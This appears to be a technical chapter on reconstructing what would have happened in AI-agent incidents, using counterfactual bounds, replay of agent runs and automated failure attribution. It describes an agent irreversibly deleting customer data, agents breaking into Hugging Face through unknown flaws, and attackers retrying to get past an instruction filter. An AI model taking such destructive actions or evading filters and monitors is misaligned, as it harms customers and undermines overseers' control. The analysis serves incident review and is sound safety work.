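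An accurate average would not have shown that the noise model was right, either. Oberst and Sontag prove that, for every noise model that fits the transition probabilities, averaging the imagined results over all the runs that the old policy might produce gives the new policy's ordinary expected result. We could instead rerun the simulator with the same random numbers and compare individual patients, but that would only test whether our noise model agrees with the programmer's. Another programmer could have used the random numbers differently, as in the three orders above, and produced the same frequencies.

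### Whether stability is reasonable or only convenient

Stability captures the sensible idea that an outcome should not change without a reason, and it excludes answers that most people would find absurd, such as outcome 3 in the example. But part of its appeal is that it comes with a noise model that is easy to compute. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) adopts the Gumbel-max model explicitly to avoid the problem that several noise models fit the same data, and mentions efficient sampling as a further advantage.

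Stability can permit outcomes that an expert would rule out. Haugh and Singal imagine a treatment with three possible results:

| | Bad | Better | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without treatment | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| With treatment | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

An untreated patient had the "better" result, and doctors know that the treatment never makes anyone worse. Stability still allows the same patient to have had the "bad" result if treated, because treatment makes "better" less likely but not "bad". The Gumbel-max model gives that outcome a probability of about 6%. A reviewer who knows how the treatment works should use that knowledge instead. *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks* (2021) proposes counterfactual ordering, a condition stronger than stability and suited to cases where actions and outcomes have a natural ranking.

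The answer can also depend on how finely the reviewer divides the outcomes, even though the incident itself is unchanged. Suppose that outcomes 1 and 4 in the first example are two ways of losing data, and the reviewer combines them. The combined outcome has a probability of 0.45 under the action taken and 0.5 under the alternative. The Gumbel-max probability that outcome 2 would have occurred anyway rises from 0.77 to 1/1.05, or about 0.95. If the reviewer distinguishes only between "outcome 2" and "anything else", the probability rises to 1, because outcome 2 is equally likely under both actions.

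For some steps, there is a plausible story behind the Gumbel-max model. Economists have long used it to describe people choosing between options, where each option has a value plus some random variation and the person picks the highest total. It might describe an engineer who can approve a request, refuse it or ask a question. It is hard to see why it would describe a disk filling up. (The agent's own choice of words is a special case, because software makes that choice and a reviewer can find out how.)

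Stability is a reasonable default when nobody knows the mechanism, as long as the reviewer states it as an assumption and fixes the list of outcomes before computing anything. The exact figure of 0.77 has much weaker support, because it depends on one of many stable models.

### Bounds over every compatible noise model

A reviewer can avoid choosing a noise model by computing the lowest and highest answers that any noise model would produce. A complete noise model specifies, for each value of the noise, which state would follow from every combination of state and action. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 10^40 ways to assign those next states, which makes the lowest and highest answers difficult to compute.

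Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that nobody has to search through them. If no hidden factor influences both the actions and the results, the bounds for a different state or action depend on just two numbers. Let r be the probability of the transition that the log records, and let s be the ordinary probability of the state we are asking about, under the alternative. Without further assumptions, the counterfactual probability of that state lies between

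max(0, (s − (1 − r)) / r) and min(1, s / r)

These are the earlier two-outcome bounds, applied to one state at a time. In the four-outcome example, r is 0.25 and s is 0.25 or 0.5, so the bounds are 0 and 1 for each of outcomes 2, 3 and 4.

Knowing only that a probability lies between 0 and 1 is uninformative, so Lally and colleagues add two assumptions. The first is stability. The second is what they call counterfactual monotonicity, which differs from the monotonicity assumption that the safer policy never causes harm where the other would not. It requires the outcome that occurred to be at least as likely in the imagined run as it ordinarily is under the alternative policy. It also requires any outcome that could have occurred but did not to be no more likely in the imagined run than it ordinarily is under that policy.

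The next table gives the results for the four-outcome example, including independent noise, which amounts to drawing chance afresh.

| Assumption | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Independent noise | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Stability | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Stability and counterfactual monotonicity | 0.5 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Gumbel-max | 0.77 | 0 | 0.23 |

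Lally and colleagues use a toy process with three states to argue for their second assumption. From state 0, the process moves to state 1 with probability 0.4, moves to state 2 with probability 0.3, and stays in state 0 with probability 0.3. From state 1, it moves to state 0 with probability 0.4 and to state 2 with probability 0.6. The log records a move from state 0 to state 1. If the process had been in state 1 instead of state 0 before that move, how likely would it have been to move to state 2?

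With no assumptions, the answer could be anything from 0 to 1. The Gumbel-max model gives 0.65, and the two assumptions together give exactly 0.6. Lally and colleagues consider 0.65 unreasonable. States 0 and 2 were equally likely and neither occurred, so there is no reason in the record to raise the probability of state 2 above its usual 0.6. In the race, the extra 0.05 arises because both losers probably had long tracks, and going faster saves more time on a long track.

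This argument is persuasive for this toy process, but counterfactual monotonicity can fail too. In the earlier example where the clean-up agent caused harm only by day, policy B would certainly have saved the data, so the correct probability is 1. But B ordinarily avoids harm in 96% of jobs, and because "no harm" was possible but did not occur, counterfactual monotonicity would cap the probability at 0.96, while stability would fix it at 0.6.

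### What the bounds look like in practice

Lally and colleagues tested their method on two versions of a grid in which an agent tries to reach a goal without entering a dangerous square, and on three other simulated tasks. For each recorded run, they looked for the policy with the best result under the least favourable compatible noise model, and compared it with the policy that looked best under the Gumbel-max model. The table gives the average width of the bounds on single transitions (excluding those with an upper bound of 0) and each policy's average worst-case score.

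| Task | Width, no assumptions | Width, both assumptions | Worst case, robust policy | Worst case, Gumbel-max policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, less chance | 0.10 | 0.08 | 346 | 304 |
| Grid, more chance | 0.65 | 0.55 | −81 | −230 |
| Sepsis | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1,660 | −85 |
| Frozen Lake | 0.36 | 0.31 | 37 | 3 |
| Aircraft | 0.19 | 0.18 | −99 | −221 |

The robust policy was bound to win this comparison because the researchers chose it for its worst-case performance, but the size of the gap is still informative. In the sepsis task, a policy that looked best under one noise model could do very badly under another that fitted the data equally well. The robust policy also has drawbacks. On the grid with more randomness, it tended to keep the recorded actions unless a change was guaranteed to help, and in one sepsis case the Gumbel-max policy did better on average.

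The two assumptions usually narrowed the bounds only slightly. Lally and colleagues take this as a sign that the assumptions are not too restrictive. A reviewer who does without them will often get bounds that are nearly as narrow. The formulas were also between 4 and 251 times as fast as the Gumbel-max calculation.

Haugh and Singal's main example is closer to an incident review. An insurer wrongly refuses to pay for a woman's mammograms, and she later dies of breast cancer. A court wants to know the probability that she would have lived if the insurer had paid. Their model has seven states, including undiagnosed and diagnosed cancer, and each step lasts six months. Haugh and Singal took the model's probabilities from real data and treated them as exact. Because nobody knows when the cancer began, they averaged over the histories that fit the record.

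In one version, the woman has a clear scan, then no scans for up to four years, and dies without a diagnosis. The probability that scans would have saved her is always above 0.85, and its bounds are about 10 percentage points apart. The stability assumption halves that gap, and the assumption that earlier treatment never leads to a worse result reduces the gap to about one point.

In the other version, doctors find the cancer one step before her death and treat it, but she dies anyway. The lower bound is then close to 0, and the upper bound is far above it. In this model, untreated invasive cancer kills about 15% of patients in six months, and treated cancer about 1%. Her death despite treatment suggests an unusually aggressive cancer, so earlier scans might not have saved her.

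The formula for a single step shows why rare events are hard to judge. Suppose the alternative normally has a 99% survival rate. If the recorded death had a probability of 15%, the lower bound on survival is (0.99 − 0.85) / 0.15, or about 0.93. If it had a probability of 1%, the lower bound is (0.99 − 0.99) / 0.01 = 0, because the alternative also fails 1% of the time and those failures could be the same cases. Incidents often involve rare events, so reviewers should expect the second situation regularly.

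### How uncertainty compounds

Suppose that at each of ten steps the log records an event that had probability 5/6, and that the alternative policy would ordinarily keep the data safe with probability 5/6. The bounds for one step are then 0.8 and 1. The data survives only if it stays safe at every step, so the lower bound falls to 0.8^10, or about 0.11, after ten steps and to about 0.01 after 20, while the upper bound remains 1.

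The noise model alone determines where the answer falls in this range. If the alternative would have been safe whenever the recorded event occurred, the data would have survived with probability 1. If the noise under the alternative is independent, the probability of survival is (5/6)^10, or about 0.16. A reviewer could report either figure from the same log and the same transition probabilities.

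Tighter bounds at each step help, but the overall lower bound still falls as the number of steps grows. With bounds of 0.98 and 1 at each step, the overall lower bound is 0.82 after ten steps and 0.36 after fifty.

The uncertainty of a counterfactual claim depends on how many steps of the imagined run differ from the log, rather than on the run's length. If the alternative differs only at the final deletion, there may be just one uncertain step, whereas if it differs from the start, nearly every step may be uncertain. It is therefore usually easier to support a claim that a late safeguard would have prevented the harm than a similar claim about a change at the beginning, even if the early change would have been the better policy.

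The range can also be wider than it needs to be. If a reviewer bounds each transition separately, the worst cases at different steps may require noise models that contradict one another. Haugh and Singal avoid this by requiring the same noise model to apply in every period. That gives tighter bounds, but ten periods took them about two hours of computing. (They could handle 100 periods in a few hours by reformulating the problem and using approximations.)

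### When the probabilities are estimates

All of these bounds assume that the transition probabilities are known exactly. In October 2026, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti removed that assumption in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*. They put a confidence interval around each transition probability and find the lowest and highest counterfactual probabilities that any values in those intervals allow. If the intervals contain all the true probabilities with 90% confidence, the resulting bounds are valid with at least 90% confidence. In their tests, they assumed that they knew which transitions were possible, but the method also works if a reviewer infers this from the runs, given a minimum probability for any possible transition.

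They tested it on the grid with less randomness, where the true average score of the policy they were evaluating was 333. For each of 100 recorded runs, they computed bounds on what that policy would have scored, then averaged the bounds.

| Data used | Average lower bound | Average upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 runs | 183 | 398 |
| 100,000 runs | 228 | 392 |
| 1,000,000 runs | 241 | 389 |
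| Exact probabilities | 249 | 387 |

Going from 10,000 runs to a million reduces the gap from 215 points to 148. Even knowing the probabilities exactly would only reduce it to 138. The remaining 138 points come from not knowing the noise model, and more runs can't remove them.

Reviewers often want to know how few of the agent's actions would have had to be different. The same paper searches for the smallest number of changes that guarantees a given average score under every compatible model. In one grid run, the agent had walked into a fire. With one change, most of the imagined runs avoided the fire but none reached the goal. With two changes, more than 60% reached it. So the claim "one different action would have prevented this" was mostly true of the fire but false of the failure to reach the goal. The Gumbel-max model often gave too low a number, so a reviewer who relied on it might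 recommend too small a correction.

### Whether an agent's world fits a list of states

These methods need a manageable list of states, but a language-model agent has no ready-made list. If each state is the whole text of a run so far, almost no state occurs twice, so nobody can estimate the transition probabilities. An imagined run would also never rejoin the logged one, because a single different word early on would make every later state different.

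The reviewer therefore has to group situations together. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) does this for an agent's actions. In its example, an agent playing a text game meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. The counterfactual replaces the bear with a lion, in a scene where option 2 is to confront the animal. A method that works on the literal output makes option 2 more likely, because the agent chose it before. The paper's method classifies the original action as cautious, then makes cautious options more likely in the new scene. On three sets of tasks, it preserved the meaning of the original behaviour better than a method that works with individual tokens.

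States, like categories, can be too coarse or too fine. Four states for the clean-up agent are easy to estimate, but they leave out which files the agent has selected and how many requests the engineer has already read that day. Leaving out glucose led to deaths among the simulated sepsis patients. Adding every detail makes the states too fine, so most of them appear in the logs once or never.

A reviewer can partly test a list of states by checking whether earlier events help to predict what happens next once the current state and action are known. If they do, the list is not good enough. Suppose that engineers approve 90% of requests in general but only 60% after they have refused one. The model should then split "request waiting" into at least two states, depending on whether the engineers have already refused a request.

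This test can also show that the model is wrong to assume independent noise at each step. If the same inattentive engineer reads all ten requests, a careless approval at step 3 is evidence about step 7. The model then has to include the engineer's attentiveness in the state, even though no log records it directly. Haugh and Singal's approach can handle such hidden states, provided someone can estimate how they change.

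Some agents work in a setting that a short list of states describes well. An agent that processes refunds through a fixed sequence of checks, with a few permitted actions at each one, is a good candidate. This approach doesn't suit the break-in at Hugging Face, because each agent's next action depended on messages from hundreds of others, and some of their most important actions used previously unknown flaws that no list of states drawn up beforehand would have included.

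## Re-running the agent from the moment of decision

A reviewer who still has the agent doesn't need to describe its world as a list of states. They can put the agent back where it was just before the decision that led to harm, change something, and let it carry on. This is replay, and it is the nearest a reviewer can get to an experiment on the incident. (The new runs draw their chance factors afresh, so they estimate how often harm follows from that position, not what would have happened in the original run.)

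For the clean-up agent, the procedure has four steps.

1. Restore the state. Rebuild the files, the running programs and everything the agent had read and written just before the deletion, in a sealed copy from which it cannot reach real customers.
2. Change one thing, such as requiring a person's approval for each deletion.
3. Continue the run to its end, many times, and count how often the data is lost.
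4. Restore the same state again, change nothing, and continue just as many times. These unchanged runs are the control.

Suppose the data survives in 41 of 50 runs with approval. That is little evidence that approval would have prevented the loss if the data also survives in 40 of 50 runs under policy A. If it survives in only 5 of the 50 runs under policy A, the harm rates from the moment of decision are 90% under policy A and 18% with approval. The usual bounds then put the probability of necessity (PN) between 0.80 and 0.91, before allowing for sampling error.

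The bounds get tighter as the control's harm rate approaches 100%. If every unchanged run ends in harm, the bounds meet, and PN equals the share of changed runs that end without harm. This calculation needs no noise model, because policy A would have destroyed the data however the remaining chance factors turned out. Unchanged runs are more likely to all end in harm when they restart from a later moment, which is another reason why claims about late safeguards are easier to support.

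### What it means to restore a state

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, distinguish three properties that people easily confuse.

- The state is restored. This covers the environment, such as files and databases, and also the running process, including its open connections and its random-number streams.
- The continuation is identical. Given the same actions and the same random inputs, the restored run matches the original bit for bit.
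- The continuation is equal in distribution. With fresh random inputs, each outcome is as frequent after restoring as it would have been in the original setting.

A reviewer can test a claim about one component, such as a monitor, without re-running the agent if the log holds the exact input to that component. To estimate how often harm follows from a given moment, the reviewer must restore the state at that moment, and the re-runs must have the same probability distribution as the original agent's continuations. The reviewer needs to be able to reproduce the original continuation exactly only for a claim about one particular path, such as "With the same random draws, the agent would have asked instead of deleting."

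Restoring a state exactly is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states from a benchmark in which tools fail at random. They used a fixed script in place of a language model, so that any difference between runs had to come from the environment. They then restored byte-identical snapshots and started each process with the same random seed as the original. The continuations still differed from the live run in 9 of 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time.

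The mismatch occurred because the snapshot didn't record the run's position in a stream of random numbers. Every tool call used up a number from that stream. Once the researchers saved and restored the position, all 24 states matched the live run at both failure rates.

Most reviewers would probably have missed the error. Five copies restored from the same snapshot agreed with one another in all 24 states because they all started from the same wrong position, so comparing copies with each other is a poor check. Pakhomov and Nijkamp detected the fault by comparing the copies with the live run. Comparing them with a state rebuilt by repeating the recorded actions from the beginning would also have worked. The final score did not reveal the fault, because the script retried failed calls until they worked and every run ended with the same score. With a real agent, a failed call may change the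 outcome, for instance if the agent deletes a folder after its search for a backup fails, but the experiment did not measure that.

When the same researchers copied saved database files back into place in another benchmark, the program kept using the versions it held in memory and gave no error message.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, used a stricter check on a coding agent. They repeated each recorded command in a fresh copy of the environment and compared the output and the changed files with the record after every step. They dropped a run at the first mismatch they couldn't explain by something trivial, such as a timestamp. This left 70 of 94 runs, or 74%. Conclusions from the runs they kept may not hold for the runs they dropped, which had printed values that vary from one run to the next.

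Agents outside a test environment are even harder to re-run. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, point to hidden state, irreversible operations and changing outside services, none of which a reviewer can reconstruct from the text of a run. A reviewer can play back an outside service's recorded responses, but this works only while the agent keeps sending the recorded requests, and a useful policy change will usually make it send different ones.

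### The agent's own chance

A reviewer can know one source of chance in a language-model agent exactly. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and software called a sampler uses a random number to pick one. If someone saved that number, or the seed that produced it, the reviewer can recover the randomness used in the agent's choice.

Suppose the agent's next token could be either "delete" or "ask". The probability of "delete" was 0.6 under the policy in force and would have been 0.4 under revised instructions. The agent chose "delete". Would it have chosen "ask" under the revised instructions?

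Imagine a sampler that draws a number between 0 and 1 and always checks "delete" first. It picks "delete" if the number is below 0.6 under the original instructions, and if it is below 0.4 under the revised ones. Since the agent deleted, the number was below 0.6. The revised instructions would have changed the choice only if the number was between 0.4 and 0.6, so the chance that the agent would have asked instead is one third.

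Another sampler checks the most probable token first. Under the original instructions that token is "delete", which the sampler picks if the random number is below 0.6. Under the revised instructions it is "ask", which the sampler picks under the same condition. Every number that led to deletion would now lead to a request, so the agent would certainly have asked.

As in the four-outcome example, the reviewer could not tell which order applied by counting the agent's choices. One third and one are also the lowest and highest answers the probabilities allow, so the reviewer has to find out which sampler was running.

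The answer is definite if the saved number is also available. If the first sampler had drawn 0.5, the agent would have asked, and if it had drawn 0.3, the agent would have deleted anyway. This requires no untestable assumption, because the mechanism is code that somebody can read. However, the answer covers only what the agent would have done next, and whether asking would have saved the data depends on the person asked.

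Research on counterfactual text has mostly assumed a Gumbel-max sampler. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) models token choice this way and reuses the same noise after changing the input. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* adds a way to infer noise that could have produced a finished text, for cases where nobody saved the original noise. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) covers the easier case, in which the noise was saved and only needs to be replayed on the changed input.

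For "delete" and "ask", the Gumbel-max model gives one third, the same as the sampler with a fixed order. It raises the probability of "delete" under the revised instructions from 0.4 to two thirds, whereas the sampler that sorts by probability lowers it to zero. A reviewer who used the Gumbel-max model for an agent that ran on a sorting sampler would get the wrong answer, and could have avoided the error by looking up which sampler the agent used.

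Saved noise also stops being informative once the texts diverge. If the revised agent writes one extra word, every later random number is paired with a different token, and the new pairing is arbitrary. Reusing the noise can determine the first decision that differs, but the reviewer has to run the agent repeatedly to study what follows.

### Models that somebody else runs

Even the first decision can't be reliably reproduced if the model doesn't compute the same probabilities twice. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, explains that a provider's computers process many customers' requests together, and that the batch size affects how the computers round numbers. The output can therefore vary even at temperature zero, which is supposed to select the most probable token every time.

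Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with identical seeds to a model hosted by an outside company, and none of the four comparable calls reproduced the earlier answer. On a model they ran themselves, all 34 calls did. Four calls are very few, and an intermediary may have discarded the seed without notice. Still, anyone who plans to rely on exact replay should first measure how often it works on the service the agent used.

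If exact replay fails, a reviewer can run the agent many times and compare how often each outcome occurs. Shah recommends also reporting how often the unchanged agent repeats its recorded action. A low rate may only mean that the original choice was unlikely. But it can also indicate that the provider has updated the model since the incident, in which case the control runs no longer represent the policy that was in force.

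### Judges who only read the transcript

Replay is laborious, so many developers instead ask a language model to read the log and identify the step that caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced this task, called automated failure attribution, as a research problem, with failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best methods correctly identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in 14.2%.

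Those scores measure agreement with human labels, which are themselves counterfactual claims. Each label identifies the decisive step, the one whose correction would have made the run succeed, and the annotators had to judge this without running anything. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of the labelled cases and considered 14 uncertain. Many of these runs contained several separate attempts at the task, each with its own mistake. In seven cases, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step.

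Shen and colleagues compared newer judges against replay results instead of labels. They restarted a coding agent from many points in each of 47 failed runs, with an average of 331 continuations per run, to estimate its chance of success after each step. That chance should fall at a step that ruined the run.

The chance of success did not fall at all at 66% of the steps that four OpenAI models blamed. Only 7 of the models' 188 answers named the step where it fell most. The two newest models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, also reported a mistake in 8 of 10 runs that had succeeded. A human annotator marked a mistake in only one of the successful runs, but the chance of success didn't fall at 5 of the 10 tested steps that the annotator had labeled.

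The figure of 7 in 188 is a somewhat unfair measure of the judges. In simulations, even the full replay procedure identified the exact step with the largest fall only 28% of the time, and in 30 of the 47 runs the agent's chance of success fell over several steps rather than at a single one. The 66% is better evidence, because the researchers measured the chance of success directly before and after each blamed step. But they often used only 16 continuations on each side, so they would have missed some falls of about ten percentage points.

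The largest fall typically came about a quarter of the way through a run, usually at a step where the agent only read something. In one case, a file search led the agent to focus on the wrong part of a program. Before that step, 9 of 32 continuations succeeded, and after it none of 32 did. The judges more often blamed a later edit, where the mistaken idea became visible in the code. Similarly, a deletion command stands out in the clean-up agent's log, but the loss may have become likely several steps earlier, when the agent misread a folder's name. Approval at the moment of deletion would still be just as good a safeguard, because the best place to stop harm can be far from the step that made it likely.

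Some failures have no decisive step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) checks, at each point of a failed run, whether the correct remaining actions could still have produced the required result. The answer changed from yes to no in only 66 of 596 failures. The share was 36% for airline tasks and 2% for retail tasks. An agent that permanently deletes data does create such a point, so reviewers may find a decisive step more often in serious incidents than in these runs.

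Letting the judge investigate can help. *Verifying the Verifiers* tested judges that could run code and tests in a sandbox. The best scored 0.833 for agreement with human annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The benefit of running code depended on the model. Running tests after the event gives the judge more information about the failure, but it doesn't continue the original agent's run under a different policy.

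### Methods that carry out the change

Four projects from 2025 and 2026 execute counterfactuals, in different ways. *Who&When Pro* damages successful runs to create a benchmark. *DoVer* and *Causal Agent Replay* start from a failed run and resume it after an intervention. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tries replacements for individual steps.

| Method | What changes | What happens next | Result |
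|---|---|---|---|
| *Who&When Pro* | An error goes into a successful run | The agent continues | 12,326 failed runs with a known faulty step |
| DoVer (Ma and colleagues) | A plan or a message between agents | The agents continue, three times per change | 17.6% to 49% of resumed runs succeed |
| CausalFlow (Bonagiri and colleagues) | One step, with three replacements tried | Real execution on one benchmark, predicted outcomes on three | 42.7% of failures repaired |
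| Causal Agent Replay (Shah) | An action, a tool's result, the history or the model | The agent continues many times | Planted causes recovered in synthetic tests |

According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, none of the four reports a measured rate at which restored, unedited runs agree with the originals. They may all restore states well, but readers can't tell without that rate.

Inserting an error into a successful run has the advantage that the faulty step is known. The method replays the run up to a chosen step, introduces an error and, as *ReCast* (2026) describes it, keeps only the runs that then fail. But the insertion can leave traces that reveal where the error is. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that in one of the benchmark's systems, an agent playing a text game, the written reasoning stopped right after the inserted error in 310 of 311 runs. Picking the last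 step with any reasoning was therefore almost always correct. A simple classifier that read each step in isolation found every error in that system and 95% in another. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3, reading whole runs of the text game, found between 56% and 59% of the errors.

Models trained on the benchmark's labels for that game scored at least 99.7%. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, those models lost between 31 and 99 percentage points, while the untrained judges lost at most 9. The trained models had evidently learned to look for where the reasoning stops. Another benchmark mixes inserted errors with natural ones. On it, a classifier reading single turns found 66% of the inserted errors but only 20% of the natural ones. Reviewers deal with natural errors, so a vendor's score on inserted ones should not reassure them much.

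In DoVer, a language model reads a failed run, guesses what went wrong and writes a corrected plan or instruction. The system then restores the run to the moment before the suspected error and resumes it with the correction. A guess counts as validated if at least two of three resumed runs succeed. It counts as refuted if the agents mostly carry out the correction and still make little progress.

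Ma and colleagues classified the guesses on three sets of tasks. Of 234 guesses, 49 were validated, 16 were partly validated, 46 were refuted and 123 were inconclusive. Often the agents had not followed the correction. In one case, a browsing agent was instructed to jump to the foot of a web page but had no command for doing so. The task became solvable after the researchers added one. An incident review likewise needs to check that a change took effect before counting its failures. If the clean-up agent never sent a request for approval, its run is not evidence about how well approval works.

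CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failures, but 354 of those repairs were on benchmarks where a model predicted the result of the changed run instead of carrying it out. Only the other 201, all repairs to computer programs, were tested by executing code. The predictions may well be right, but they are a transcript judge's opinions.

### Counting any success among several tries

An agent that succeeds in 10% of unchanged reruns has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41). If a team tries five repairs and reports that one of them worked, that success may therefore be due to chance.

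CausalFlow marks a step as responsible if any of three replacements leads to success. If each replacement had a 10% chance of succeeding for reasons unrelated to the step, at least one of the three would succeed 27% of the time. Trying three replacements at each of ten steps would produce at least one apparent cause in 96% of runs.

DoVer's rule of two successes in three is stricter. If the unchanged agents would succeed 10% of the time, a useless correction would pass 3% of the time. At 20% it would pass 10% of the time, and at 50%, half the time. The rule's reliability therefore depends heavily on the unchanged agents' success rate. In the first round, before any corrections, they had solved 2 of 28 tasks in one set, 19 of 45 in another and 2,186 of 2,400 in a set of mathematics problems. A system that solves 91% of such problems would surely have solved some of its failures on a second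 attempt. DoVer's highest success rate, 49%, was on this mathematics set, so it is the weakest evidence of whether the corrections helped.

Ma and colleagues compared DoVer with two methods that criticise the finished run and then revise the answer or add another round. Neither method rescued any of 26 failed cases. But their main results include no unchanged reruns from the same checkpoints, which are needed to separate the effect of the correction from the effect of a second attempt.

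The remedy is to give the control as many tries as the changed agent and score both by the same rule. If at least one of five tries succeeds in 60% of cases with the repairs and 41% without them, the repairs account for 19 percentage points. Reporting each group's success rate per try is better still, because that rate doesn't depend on the number of tries.

Shah builds the control into the method. Its basic operation keeps everything before a step as recorded, draws that step again from the unchanged policy, and runs the agent forward, which redraws all the later steps too. Suppose the clean-up agent lists the files at step 2 and picks the wrong folder at step 5. Redrawing step 2 gives the agent another chance at step 5, so the harmless listing seems to matter. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which redrawing still makes a detectable difference to whether the harm occurs.

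Two steps can also cause a failure jointly. In one of Shah's tests, a run fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. Each goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn, and both went wrong in the recorded run. Redrawing either one alone reduces the chance of failure from 100% to 30%, a drop of 70 points. Redrawing both reduces it to 9%, a drop of 91 points. The Shapley value, a standard method of dividing a joint effect into fair shares, gives each step half of the 91 points, or 45.5. Shah's program estimated the shares at 44 and 45 points. For a question about prevention, though, the relevant number is 70, because redrawing one step alone would have reduced the chance of failure by that much.

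Those tests used small artificial models with known causes, and they show that the arithmetic works. Shah excludes real tools with side effects, but most incidents are worth reviewing because they involve such tools.

### Edits that change more than intended

Step 2 of the procedure, changing one thing, is the hardest to do properly when the change is to text. Adding "Ask before you delete anything important" to the clean-up agent's instructions might make it send approval requests, but it might also make it choose fewer files to delete. If losses then fell, a reviewer could wrongly credit the people who approve deletions.

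Aditya and Gerson studied the motives behind models' questionable actions as part of a research programme called MATS. They consider careful edits to the prompt or environment their most effective way of testing an explanation, but they also ask, "how can you determine what your counterfactual actually changes?" In one of their experiments, the model Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email to investors and found a document revealing that the company's main client used the company's product to watch and target a population. The model disclosed the problem in 65% of runs, but never did so when the researchers replaced the document's troubling content with something mundane.

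Removing the ethical content lowered the rate to 35%, more than any other single edit. Only combining several edits brought it close to zero, at about 3%. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect by itself but lowered the rate once several stronger influences had been removed. So an edit that makes no difference in a replay may still target a real cause that others were masking. A reviewer who tests one change at a time and finds no effect should say that this change alone made no difference when the agent was re-run from this state, and try combinations before ruling a cause out.

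The mere presence of extra text can also affect an agent. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) reports an experiment that inserted records of failed actions into an agent's history without changing its environment. One such record lowered the success rate by 4.3 to 4.7 percentage points, and three lowered it by 8.2 to 8.8. Neutral text of the same length also lowered it, and the failures themselves accounted for only 1.9 to 3.8 points across the comparisons. A reviewer who adds a warning to the agent's instructions should therefore run a second control that replaces the warning with an irrelevant passage of equal length.

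How a model responds to a text also depends on the text's apparent source. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which models saw the same wrong statement either as their own thought or as coming from a user or a tool. Changing the apparent source changed how often the models explicitly corrected the statement by 23 to 93 percentage points. A warning in a tool's output is therefore a different policy from the same warning in the user's instructions.

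Editing an agent's history can also put it in a situation that could never have occurred. Suppose a reviewer deletes the clean-up agent's earlier mistake from its history but leaves the files where the mistake moved them. The history and the server no longer match, so the agent's behaviour may be weak evidence of what would have happened without the mistake. To learn the mistake's full effect, the reviewer should restore the state from before it happened.

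To test a confirmation step, the company can build it into the tool, which is cleaner than editing the instructions. A delete command then waits for approval instead of running at once. Before its first deletion, the agent reads exactly what it read in the original run, so any difference in the outcome must come from the approval itself or from how the agent reacts to waiting.

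## Accounting for how people and other agents would have reacted

If a delete command has to wait for approval, somebody must answer the request. Under policy A, the clean-up agent never asked, so the log contains no answer. The same gap appears whenever a different policy would have given someone something new to respond to. Users, operators, attackers and other agents all react to what an agent does, and the log records only their reactions to what it actually did. A reviewer can hold their recorded behaviour fixed, simulate their reactions, or let them respond again.

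Holding behaviour fixed assumes that other people and agents would not have noticed the change, or would have had no time to react. That is reasonable for a backup program that runs at midnight whatever the agent does, or for a pedestrian in the last half-second before a crash. Over longer periods, the assumption understates the benefit of the alternative policy when people trying to avoid harm would have helped, and overstates it when attackers would have looked for another way in. Suppose a filter stops 80% of malicious instructions, including the one in the log. A replay with the recorded attack will show no harm, but an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has an 89% chance of getting past the filter at least once.

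Simulating people assumes that the model responds as they would have. A language model could simulate the engineer who reads the agent's requests, but it may read the fortieth request as carefully as the first, whereas a tired engineer will not. The reviewer should compare the model's answers to real requests with the answers engineers gave.

Reviewers can also easily simulate people who behave better than real ones. *Who is Responsible?* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides responsibility for a crash by computing how likely it would have been if some of the road users had acted differently at a given moment. The rest keep their recorded actions for that step, and from the next step on everyone follows whatever policy makes a crash least likely. This shows what road users could have avoided by cooperating perfectly, which is more than real road users would have avoided.

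Rerunning the other participants in an incident works best when they are software. The reviewer restores all the agents to the same point in the incident, changes one, and lets the rest respond. This assumes that the reviewer has every agent that mattered, along with its memory and messages. For the break-in at Hugging Face, that would mean hundreds of agents. Nobody can restore people to an earlier state, and those involved now know how the incident ended. A company can put other people in the same position without warning them, but that measures how often such people respond well, not what a particular person would have done.

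Most reviews will need to treat different parties in different ways, and the reviewer should state how they treated each one. It helps to start with the most extreme reactions a party could have had. If the data would have survived whether the engineer approved the deletion or refused it, the reviewer doesn't need to predict what the engineer would have done.

### An alert that someone has to act on

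Suppose a monitor would have alerted the engineer on shift when the clean-up agent began deleting the customer's files, and the deletion took ten minutes. To save the data, the engineer would have had to see the alert, understand it and stop the agent within that time. The log shows that the engineer did nothing about the agent. Assuming that they would still have done nothing, or that they would have responded perfectly, settles whether the alert would have worked without any evidence about how the engineer would have reacted.

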